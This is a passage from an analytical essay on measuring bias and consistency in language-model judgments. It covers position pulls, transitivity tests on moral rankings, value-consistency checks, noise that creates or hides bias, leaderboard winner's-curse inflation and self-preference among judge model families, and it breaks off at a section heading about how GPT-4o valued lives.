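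The effect may instead be *masked by saturation*. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas, and its average pulls were close to zero. But the fitted curve gives it a strong pull toward "no" (m/s = −1.2) and a weaker one toward the first option (m/s = 0.4). At an exact tie, the pull toward "no" alone would make it favour an action 23% of the time when "yes" stands for the action and 77% when "no" does. These estimates depend heavily on three dilemmas, so they are more useful as a reason to test more near ties than as a measurement.

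In other cases the size of the pull, m, is *unresolved*. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had a width, s, of only 0.03, so its answers switched very abruptly. A pull of 0.05 would then create a gap of 68 points at an exact tie but less than 1 point at a stance of 0.2. Unless some dilemmas fall very close to the tie, the data fit a wide range of values for m. Only new dilemmas closer to the tie could narrow that range, so more repeats of the same ones would not help.

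### Which verdicts flip

Typed decision models return probabilities, which can be used to check whether irrelevant cues mainly change close calls. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, published in October 2026, grouped the verdicts of eight such models by the probability of the chosen answer before the cue appeared. Across all but two of the tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of probability roughly halved the odds of a flip, so a 30% chance would fall to about 17%, 9% and 4% over the next three steps.

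JEV changed 46% of the verdicts it gave with a probability below 0.6, but 3 of the 1,293 it gave with a probability of 0.9 or more. The study cites a similar result by Li and colleagues for reversing the order of two answers. The study's figures are raw flip rates, which don't subtract the changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated, but most of the typed models almost never changed a verdict in that case.

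Huang's curve predicts this pattern for a modest pull, which can overturn a verdict only when the stance is weak. A cue that overturns confident verdicts must either have a much stronger pull or have changed how good the answer is.

The two exceptions were an emotional tone and a fake citation in the better answer. Both flipped even confident verdicts. The emotional tone reduced the median typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the citation reduced it from 66% to 41%. But the emotional versions were rewrites and may also have been less clear. Some of the citations were implausible, which could be a fair reason to trust an answer less, so it is uncertain how much of either effect is bias.

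A cue can also move a model's probability without changing its verdict. The median typed model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts when the cue was a citation in the worse answer, a reversed order, a claim about what most people prefer or an emotional tone. Its verdict flipped about as often. These shifts matter if the probability is used as a score, such as a reward in training, but not if only the verdict is used.

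A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong verdict. On one set of questions, Solar Decide gave its chosen answers an average probability of 90%, but only 67% of them were correct. Among the eight models, the better-calibrated ones were not less biased.

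## Testing whether answers fit together

A researcher can also compare a model's answers to logically connected questions. If a model ranks plan A above plan B and plan B above plan C, it should rank A above C. A researcher can check this condition, called *transitivity*, without knowing which plan is best. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, gives this as the main attraction of consistency checks. People often disagree about the right answer to a conceptual question but agree on how the answers to related questions should fit together. Similar constraints apply to probability estimates, since the probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one.

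The argument from a violation has three premises: a model with a settled judgment about the plans ranks them, answers that come from one ranking are transitive, and this model's answers are not transitive. If all three are true, the answers don't come from a settled judgment.

Each premise can fail. The first fails if a judge has firm views but uses different criteria for different pairs, because no single ranking then describes those views. The second holds only if the judge never makes random errors. The third assumes that all three questions present the plans in the same way, because a bias toward the option listed first could also produce the violation.

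### Cycles that chance produces

Suppose a model has no preference among plans A, B and C, and decides each pairwise comparison by a fair coin toss. The three answers can form eight equally likely patterns. Two of these are cycles, in which either A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or all three results are reversed. Random answers therefore produce a cycle 1 time in 4 and are transitive the other 3 times.

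Now suppose that the model does rank the plans A, B, C, and that each answer follows this ranking with probability p. One cycle needs two answers that follow the ranking and one that doesn't, and the other needs the opposite:

chance of a cycle = p × p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p = p(1 − p)

| Chance that an answer follows the ranking | Answers that change on repetition | Triples that form a cycle |
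|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 42% | 21% |
| 80% | 32% | 16% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 99% | 2% | 1% |

Answers change on repetition at a rate of 2p(1 − p), and the cycle rate is half that. A researcher who asks every question twice can therefore estimate how many cycles noise alone would produce. The estimate is usually a little high, because preferences tend to be stronger between plans that are further apart in the ranking. If the model follows its ranking 70% of the time for neighbouring plans and 90% of the time for A against C, the cycle rate is 13%.

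The number of cycles grows quickly with the number of options. Seven options contain 35 triples, so a model that follows its ranking in 90% of comparisons would produce about three cycles in one round. Finding three cycles would therefore not be evidence that the model lacks a ranking.

The number of cycles is also a poor guide to how far the answers are from a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who always prefers the larger of two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 would create one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 would create 100, one for each number in between.

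### One ranking with errors or several rankings

Psychologists have argued for decades about how to separate real intransitivity from noise. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, counted someone as preferring one option to another only if they chose it more than half the time, so that occasional errors would not matter. These majority preferences should be transitive, a condition known as *weak stochastic transitivity*.

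Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the better odds when the difference was large, which produces a cycle of preferences. He screened 18 Harvard students, selected the eight whose first answers fitted this rule, and had them compare each pair of gambles 20 times.

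One student chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them in Tversky's tests. All the violations were in the direction he had predicted, which random errors would not explain.

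Tversky had judged significance using the standard chi-square distribution. This distribution can be wrong for transitivity, which is a set of inequalities, when the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of what the inequalities allow. Falmagne and Iverson (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, reanalysed the data with a corrected distribution and, according to Regenwetter and colleagues, found only one significant violation. Over the following decades, hundreds of papers cited Tversky's result, but few cited the correction. A later Bayesian analysis again favoured Tversky's conclusion.

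Regenwetter and colleagues raised a deeper objection, that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even when she has a transitive ranking every day. In their example, a professor always meets a student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is closest to her classroom. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her rankings on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

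Her choices come from a *mixture* of rankings, which has its own test. If someone ranks A above B on 90% of occasions and B above C on 90%, at least one of these fails on at most 20% of occasions. On the other 80%, A must rank above C. In general:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This is the *triangle inequality*, and it must hold for every triple in every order. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other:

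| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices transitive? | Could be a mixture of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | Yes | No |

If the professor drew a new ranking at random for each comparison, a third of her triples would be cycles, compared with 25% if she flipped a coin. So a cycle rate above 25% can still come from transitive rankings.

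The mixture test found a clear violation for only one of the eight students in Tversky's data. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened and three sets of gambles. Only 2 of the 54 sets of answers significantly violated the mixture model, and both came from the same person.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, replied that percentages can hide intransitivity as well as exaggerate it. A person could give a full cycle in every one of 100 rounds of questions, 66 times in one direction and 34 times in the other. Their percentages would be almost identical to the professor's and would satisfy the triangle inequality, even though no round was transitive.

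Birnbaum recommends looking at the whole pattern of answers in each round and asking each question twice. His *true-and-error* model assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a round and makes independent errors. For example, if 18% of answers change between two copies of a question, the error rate is 10%. A researcher can then estimate which patterns remain after allowing for errors. Using this method, Birnbaum and a colleague estimated that about 1% of 327 people were truly intransitive on one set of three gambles.

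A language model that answers each comparison in a separate conversation has no rounds in this sense, so the probabilities for the pairs describe its behaviour completely. Birnbaum's distinction matters when the model makes several comparisons in one conversation.

### Moral rankings in five models

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied this kind of test to language models. Members of the same group have since used it to study moral judgment in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026). They asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. In one situation, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, the US ambassador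 jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

Seven principles make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues wrote out all 21 at six levels of severity and in both print orders, which gives 12 choice sets per model and 60 in total. They read each choice probability from the first token of the answer, with reasoning turned off, and applied three tests to each set:

- **Single ranking:** one ranking agrees with the model's choice at least 50% of the time on every pair.
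- **Firm ranking:** one ranking agrees at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- **Mixture:** some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities.

| Model | Single ranking | Firm ranking | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
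| All | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the models' choices have only weak or unstable order. The choices are still far from random, because 36 transitive sets are many more than chance would produce. Only 0.24% of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 choices are transitive, so 60 sets of coin tosses would contain 0.14 transitive sets on average.

Both the single-ranking test and the mixture test can also fail a set for a tiny departure, so the number of failures doesn't show how inconsistent the models were. Probabilities of 51%, 51% and 49% form a cycle, but three near ties would look the same. The mixture test rejects 100%, 100% and 95% because it assumes that a model that never deviates on the first two pairs can't deviate on the third. Llama 4 had a set that passed the firm-ranking test and still failed the mixture test.

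Passing can also mislead, because position bias alone can produce a transitive ranking. If a researcher prints every pair in the order of one master list and the model always picks the first situation, its choices form a ranking that matches the list exactly. Reversing the order within each pair reverses the ranking. Gemini came close to this at the fifth level of severity. Its ranking was transitive in each print order, but the two rankings disagreed on 20 of the 21 pairs. Both sets count toward the 36, although position must have decided almost every choice.

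Reversing the print order changed the ranking, or the triples that violated it, in 26 of the 30 comparisons. The 26 include small changes, such as GPT-5.2 swapping two neighbouring principles at the first level. In 8 of the 30, the reversal changed whether the set passed the single-ranking test.

The result may also differ for models that reason before answering. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of transitivity and related axioms, but substantially fewer when models used more reasoning tokens.

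*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives more support to the idea of several rankings. It tested a stricter condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*, under which a model that prefers A to B and B to C must choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C. gpt-oss-20b violated this condition on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a study of whom a self-driving car should spare. The violations were larger than sampling noise could explain and remained after controls for the prompt. The professor would also fail this test, so the result is evidence against a single noisy ranking but not against a mixture. Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to fit the probabilities exactly, and a mixture can fail that standard but still predict choices better than a single ranking.

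### How averaging can create an order

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 probabilities for each pair. The averages passed both the single-ranking and the mixture test for every model except Llama 4. The rankings from the other four models all put physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. Gemini's averages passed the mixture test although none of its 12 separate sets of probabilities had, which Wasson and colleagues call an *aggregation artifact*.

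In this example, the first two rows are cycles in opposite directions, and both violate the triangle inequality. Their average passes both the cycle test and the triangle inequality test.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, B, C |

Averaging can turn a failure into a pass on the test for a mixture of rankings, but never a pass into a failure, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture of rankings. Under the single-ranking test, averaging can create an order or destroy one. It destroys the order in the professor's three daily rankings, which are each transitive but average to a cycle.

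The artifact is less general than Wasson and colleagues suggest. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth level of severity in both print orders, although they write that the averaged rankings matched none of the separate sets. GPT-5.2 also passed the single-ranking test in 10 of its 12 sets, so averaging did not create most of the order in its answers.

Their average also combines results across both print order and severity level. Averaging over print order cancels position bias, which is usually desirable, but averaging over severity levels pools situations that the model may have good reason to rank differently. Averaging only the two print orders at each severity level would have separated the two effects.

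The shared ranking may reflect how serious the situations were rather than moral principles. Human raters had judged the physical-care situations more serious than the loyalty situations at every level, so a model that only picked the more serious situation would also tend to put physical care first and loyalty last.

### Whether stated prices fit one set of values

Transitivity concerns only the order of preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the sizes of preferences also fit together. They gave six models a description of what a person wants and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For one type of question, the models estimated the most the person would pay for an item. For the other, they saw two items with their prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change for the person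 to find both offers equally good.

Suppose the model's answer is that the person would pay up to $400 for flight A and $450 for flight B. If A costs $300 and B costs $380, the person gains $100 from A and $70 from B. B's price would have to fall by $30 to make the offers equally good, so the answer to the second question should be −$30.

The study asked 300 questions across nine combinations of product type and personal description. Each model answered every question 15 times, for 4,500 answers per model. For each combination, Ford and colleagues looked for the dollar values that came closest to reproducing all the average answers. They assumed only that the benefit of an offer is its value minus its price, and nothing about what gives an item its value. They then resampled the answers to each question to estimate how much misfit would come from random variation between repeated answers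 alone.

No model's answers fitted one set of values throughout. Five models failed in all nine combinations, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The typical misfit was 2% to 6% of the average price for flights and apartments. It was 19% to 45% for hotels, though the hotel questions were structured differently.

Two further tests located the inconsistencies. The first checked whether a direct comparison of two offers matched the sum of two smaller steps between them. Depending on the model, 6% to 69% of these checks found a significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The second checked whether the answers about pairs matched the answers about single items, and 42% to 88% differed significantly.

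Most of the differences didn't change which offer the model preferred. The two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers in only 1 to 6 of the 48 pairs. For GPT-5.5, the answers differed significantly in 40 pairs, but the preference reversed in only one. These inconsistencies therefore matter more for a system that uses the dollar amounts than for one that only picks the better offer.

Qwen had the largest misfit for hotels, at 45%. It still had the fewest significant violations, probably because its answers varied more between repeats, which makes inconsistency harder to establish. Counting significant violations would therefore wrongly make the noisiest model look the most consistent.

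Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people's stated prices also depend on how a question is framed. The results show that the two types of question are not interchangeable, but they do not show which one better reflects what the person wants. A person might also depart from the assumption that benefit equals value minus price because of a tight budget rather than confusion.

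### Contradictions in moral reasoning

Consistency is harder to test in free text, because someone has to decide what counts as a contradiction. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small open models on four moral scenarios. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three each in the spirit of deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism (by outcomes) and virtue ethics (by character). Each model answered each of the 36 prompts once. Gemini-based software and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers looked for conflicts among the answers to each group of three prompts.

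They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure is seven of nine pairs, from one scenario about lying to a mother with dementia, under deontology. Over all scenarios and models, their results amount to conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics, or 25%, 19% and 8%. (The averages printed in the paper for the last two are higher, at 22% and 14%.)

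These rates are weak evidence that the models lack settled principles. The prompts in a group were meant to differ only in phrasing, but some contain arguments for opposite conclusions. According to one, lying to the mother violates a universal duty, and according to another, telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both end with the question "Is this morally correct?" A model could reasonably stress different considerations in reply to each.

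The standard for counting two statements as a conflict was also loose. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B first wrote that the morality of the choice depends on motives and consequences, and later that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency because the statements are not equivalent, but they could both be true. Because the study used only one answer per prompt, some of the conflicts may also come from random variation between answers to the same prompt.

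### Consistent bias and inconsistent leans

A biased judge can be highly reliable, and it can also pass every test of consistency. If a judge always prefers the longer of two essays, its choices are transitive, because lengths can be ranked. *Revealed Rationality* notes more generally that coherence doesn't restrict which objective the behaviour serves. Failing consistency checks can count against a claim that a model has settled values, but passing them doesn't show that the values are good or even that they concern the right thing.

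A model's choices can be consistent with one another and still be biased. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investment portfolios and scored from 0.957 (Qwen 3 8B) to a perfect 1.000 (Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's models) on a transitivity index. Yet every open-weight model except Gemma 4 favoured the first option in the menu to some degree.

A model can make inconsistent choices and still reliably favor one group. Suppose a model compares three plans that help children and three that help adults. It prefers the children's plan in all nine mixed pairs, but among the children's plans it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A on every run. No single ranking fits all of these choices. A utility scale fitted to them, like the one behind the disputed claim about how GPT-4o values lives, would therefore misrepresent its choices among the children's plans.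 Its preference for helping children over adults would still be as strong as the nine mixed pairs could show.

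## How noise can look like bias, and hide it

Random errors often cancel out when a researcher averages many answers. But some measures add the errors up instead, and on some scales the errors all go in the same direction.

### Measures that ignore direction

Any measure that ignores the sign of a difference will be above zero even if the difference is pure noise. Suppose a model is asked separately for the probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is not true, which should sum to 1. If both answers are right on average but vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the sum will miss 1 by about 0.056 on average, even though the average signed deviation is zero.

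Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this check on JEV with 480 pairs of questions, one asking whether a label applied to a text and the other whether it did not. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average. To measure the repeat noise, they sent every question twice. The change in the sum between runs contains the noise of both, so it is typically √2 times as large as the noise in one. Dividing the average change by √2 gave 0.013, which is roughly the deviation a perfectly consistent model with the same repeat noise would show. The average signed deviation was +0.054, so most of JEV's inconsistency was in one direction.

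In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested a more complex rule on seven models. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory will stay open, and there is a 26% chance that the newspaper is careful. If the chance of closure is 11% when the newspaper is careful and 37% when it is not, the overall chance of closure must be 0.26 × 0.11 + 0.74 × 0.37, or about 30%. Potash asked the models for each of these probabilities separately, then measured the gap, in log-odds, between each model's direct answer for the overall chance and the answer computed from its other probabilities.

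GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, when the sign was ignored. Potash then asked some of the questions in three wordings and estimated the part of the gap that persisted:

persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − variance between wordings / 3

The subtraction is needed because averaging three wordings leaves some noise. GLM's gaps varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.53, so even without any persistent inconsistency, its three-wording averages would typically be 0.53/√3, or 0.31, away from zero. After the subtraction, the persistent gap was 0.11 for GLM (95% interval 0 to 0.25) and 0.28 for Gemini (0.10 to 0.40). Potash concludes that GLM's inconsistency is mostly instability, which averaging would reduce, while Gemini's would remain. The intervals overlap, so this difference between the models is less certain than Potash's conclusion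 implies.

A signed average would not have been enough either. Gemini's was only −0.11, because its persistent gaps went in different directions on different items.

### The inward pull on a bounded scale

Noise can also shift a signed average if the scale has ends. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and that they misread each memory with probability d. If the true share of cases is p, the average estimate is:

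p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.05 becomes 0.14 on average, 0.50 stays the same and 0.95 becomes 0.86. Misreadings are equally likely in both directions, but when an event is rare, there are many more non-events than events to misread.

This pull can look like prejudice. Suppose 5% of borrowers in one group and 50% in another will default, and a model's underlying judgments match these rates. With d = 0.1, the model would report 14% and 50% on average. A researcher who knew the true rates would find that the model exaggerates the risk for the first group only.

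To separate this effect from other biases, Costello and Watts used a rule that holds for any two events:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In the rule P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, noise adds the same amount, d, to the average estimate of each probability, and the two plus signs and two minus signs cancel it. In an experiment with 83 people and 12 pairs of weather events, the left side averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, very close to zero. Yet in 49% of cases, the same people rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone or B alone, which is impossible. Rules with one more plus sign than minus signs, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0, should average d instead of zero, and rules with two more should average 2d. A second experiment found both patterns.

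The second experiment was less favourable to the balanced rules. The rule above averaged −3.90, and another balanced rule averaged +3.82. Costello and Watts combined the two and reported a mean of −0.01, but each average alone would be more than three standard errors from zero if its 594 values were independent.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied such rules to four models that are now old (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models), using 24 pairs of events. The deviations grew with the number of extra plus signs, as they do in people. The larger models deviated less.

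This pattern is weak evidence that noise is the cause. Zhu and Griffiths favour a different theory, in which each estimate combines a small sample with a prior belief centred on 50%. Its formula for the average estimate has the same form as Costello and Watts's, so the rules cannot distinguish the two theories. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would also produce the pattern. So would a model that added the same amount, c, to every probability, because c would cancel or accumulate as d does.

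Asking about an event and its opposite distinguishes noise from a constant added to every answer. Under Costello and Watts's model, noise raises one average estimate by as much as it lowers the other, so the two sum to exactly 1. If a language model adds c to every answer, they sum to 1 + 2c. JEV's deviation of +0.054 is therefore evidence of something other than symmetric noise.

Li and colleagues' other questions show where this deviation comes from. Exactly one of three labels applied to each text, so the probabilities for the three labels should have summed to 1, but JEV's summed to 1.14. Under the noise model, three such probabilities sum to 1 + d, so d would have to be 0.14. The table compares the averages the model predicts for this value of d with JEV's actual averages.

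| Question | Consistent answers | Noise with d = 0.14 | JEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.38 | 0.380 |
| Is it one of the other two? | 0.667 | 0.62 | 0.624 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.62 | 0.674 |

A pull toward 0.5 fits the first two kinds of question almost exactly, but it doesn't fit the questions that contain the word "not". A single error rate also can't be the whole explanation, because an error rate d of 0.14 would keep JEV's average answers between 0.14 and 0.86, and JEV gave some probabilities below 0.10 or above 0.90.

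Inward noise cannot explain the inconsistency in Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities. Its probabilities for the three labels summed to 0.71, and such noise would only raise the sum. In 196 of the 480 pairs, it answered "no" both to a statement and to its negation. When the model wrote its probabilities as numbers, the deviation for opposite statements changed from −0.264 to +0.054. The strong pull toward "no" therefore came with the first-token method, and a researcher who used only that method could have mistaken the pull for the model's judgment.

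### Picking the largest effect

Noise also looks like bias when a researcher tests many cues and reports the one with the largest effect. Suppose none of 20 cues has any effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The largest estimate will be about 5.6 points on average.

Reporting only significant results causes a similar problem. If a cue has a true effect of 3 points and the standard error is 3, an estimate must reach about 5.9 points to be significant. Every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least about twice the true effect.

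Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this inflation on public leaderboards, where the top model leads partly by luck. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled this difference to account for the smaller samples, which gave an estimate of how much luck inflated the published top score.

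On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of the 173 models tied for the lead at 79.2%. The method estimates that this score was inflated by about 0.9 points. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The average error in the top score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. A researcher studying bias can also split the items, choosing the most interesting cue on one half and reporting its effect on the other. Using more items also reduces the inflation, but only by the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many items.

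### Corrupted text and one-sided changes

"Noise" sometimes means errors in the text a model reads, and these can shift its judgments in a consistent direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 3,822 responses that Llama 3.1 8B had written to questions about two named people. In one example, two employees work a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. Four judge models decided whether each response supported the first person, the second person or neither. Ryu and colleagues call a verdict for either person biased and "neither" neutral. They then added typing errors to about 27% of the words and asked the judges again.

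| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 120 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 1.3 |

Repeat noise would not produce this asymmetry, because it changes verdicts equally often in both directions. It would have split Llama's 242 changes about 121 to 121. The three open models also had little repeat noise, because they always chose their most likely token. The typing errors therefore lowered Llama's share of neutral verdicts by 238 out of 3,822, or about 6 percentage points. GPT-5.4's split of 30 to 24 could easily be chance.

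Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must take in the whole response to reach a neutral verdict, but can reach a biased one from a single surviving fragment. If so, corruption would destroy neutral verdicts more easily than biased ones.

Another possibility is that the neutral verdicts were closer calls. Suppose the judge gives each response a score and calls it neutral on one side of a boundary and biased on the other. Corruption moves every score by one point, up or down with equal chance. If 480 of Llama's roughly 2,100 neutral verdicts lay within a point of the boundary, but only 4 of its 1,700 biased ones did, about 240 neutral verdicts would become biased and about 2 biased verdicts would become neutral, even though corruption pushed equally in both directions. Close calls do flip more easily in general, as seen with the typed decision models.

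The results with heavier corruption don't settle the question. If neutral verdicts changed more often only because they were closer to the boundary, larger random shifts should start to change the biased ones too, and the ratio should fall. Llama's ratio did fall, from 120 to 50 (403 changes from neutral against 8 to neutral), with the heaviest typing errors. But the 120 is based on only two changes to neutral, and the ratio for all four judges together rose slightly, from 7.5 to 7.8.

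When Ryu and colleagues combined typing errors with informal spelling and missing punctuation, Llama changed 471 of its verdicts, 393 to the second person, 78 to the first and none to neutral. Its biased verdicts changed almost as often as its neutral ones, with 11% of biased verdicts switching from one person to the other and 14% of neutral verdicts becoming biased. If neutral lay between the two people on a single scale, some of the biased verdicts that changed should have become neutral.

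The explanation based on surviving fragments doesn't predict this pattern either. Fragments should favour whichever person the response mentions, but Llama switched to the second person five times as often as to the first. Even on clean text, it chose the second person about twice as often. Ryu and colleagues note that corruption seems to amplify this existing preference. I think the simplest explanation is that Llama falls back on the second option when the text is hard to read, which would be a position or label bias. The study did not test this by reversing the order of the names.

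Under the same combined corruption, Qwen3 8B's neutral verdicts instead moved to both people, 72 to the first and 106 to the second, so a default answer explains much less. Either of the other explanations could be right. A researcher could compare them by matching neutral and biased verdicts that had the same probability on clean text. If the neutral ones still flipped more often, closeness to the boundary would not be the reason.

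### When the null value is not zero

A measure can also suggest a bias because its expected value without any bias is not zero. One example comes from the study by Awuni and colleagues, in which four model families judged one another's answers. The obvious test of whether a judge favours its own family is to compare its support for that family's answers with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support and the other families' answers an average of 46.0%, a difference of 16 percentage points.

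But Qwen also wrote the best answers. Over all four judges, its answers received 56.3% of the support, 6.3 points above the average of 50%, so the other three families must have averaged 2.1 points below it. A Qwen judge with no family preference would still have shown a difference of 8.4 points between Qwen's answers and the others.

The solution is to compare different judges on the same answers. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's extra support was 7.6 points. The table gives both measures in rounded percentage points.

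| Family | Own answers minus others' answers, same judge | Value expected with no family preference | Own judge minus other judges, same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +16.0 | +8.4 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | +5.7 | −2.6 | +8.4 |
| Llama | +5.6 | +2.3 | +3.4 |
| Yi | −0.4 | −8.0 | +7.6 |

By the first measure, Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks fair, though they favoured their own families equally. Across the four families, that measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality. The overall family preference was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). The average of the first column is also 6.7, because differences in quality cancel out over all families, so the first measure still gives the correct average.

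Awuni and colleagues also checked whether real differences in quality could explain the remaining preference. They added human verdicts on a subset of pairs to a regression, and the coefficient for family preference barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. However, the two human judges agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they labelled.

### How noise hides a real bias

The inward pull that creates false biases near the ends of a scale also shrinks real ones. Suppose a model approves 50% of applications from one group and 70% from another, and random errors reverse 10% of its verdicts. The approval rates become 50% and 66%, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 16. If the errors reverse 25% of verdicts, the gap is only 10 points. Testing more items would measure the smaller gap more precisely but would not restore the original one.

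Noise weakens correlations as well. Under classical test theory:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If two measures of the same bias have a true correlation of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.38. A low correlation between two measures may therefore mean only that one of them is unreliable.

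Ties can hide a preference too. Awuni and colleagues averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders, and 62.3% of the resulting scores were full or partial ties. Suppose position decides a judge's verdict on 55% of pairs, and on the rest the judge favours its own model family by 30 points. Averaging turns the 55% into ties, so the measured preference is only 0.45 × 30, or 13.5 points.

Noise also widens confidence intervals, which can make an erratic judge look unbiased. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Solar Decide had confirmed biases in three of twelve tests, the fewest of the eight typed decision models. But on one of the two question sets, it changed about one in ten verdicts when given the same prompt again. Its probabilities moved by about 0.10 on repetition, compared with 0.003 for the median typed model. Seven of its tests were unclear, and only two showed that any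 bias was small. Ranking the models by their number of confirmed biases would reward Solar Decide for being inconsistent.

### "No bias found" and "bias shown to be small"

The study classed a test as unclear if its 95% interval included the 5-point threshold, and as showing no bias only if the whole interval was below that threshold. An estimate of 1 point does not differ significantly from zero whether its interval runs from −1 to 3 or from −7 to 9, but only the narrower interval shows that any bias is small.

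The number of items needed depends on the noise. Suppose a researcher compares the original answer on each item with the answers to one cued prompt and one repeated prompt, and exactly one of those two answers differs from the original on 20% of items. If the cue has no effect, the standard error of the excess is √(0.20/n), where n is the number of items. The researcher would need about 310 items for a 95% interval of 5 points on either side of zero, or about 80 if only 5% of items differed in this way. These are minimums, because the estimate will rarely be exactly zero.

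Statistical significance can be especially misleading when comparing models. Potash detected a persistent inconsistency in GPT-6.1 Sol but not in Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.13, and 0.00 for Opus 5.5, with an interval reaching 0.14. The upper limits are therefore almost the same, about 3.5 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Both models are consistent enough if a gap of that size is too small to matter, but otherwise neither has been shown to be.

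## A disputed case: how GPT-4o was said to value lives in different countries

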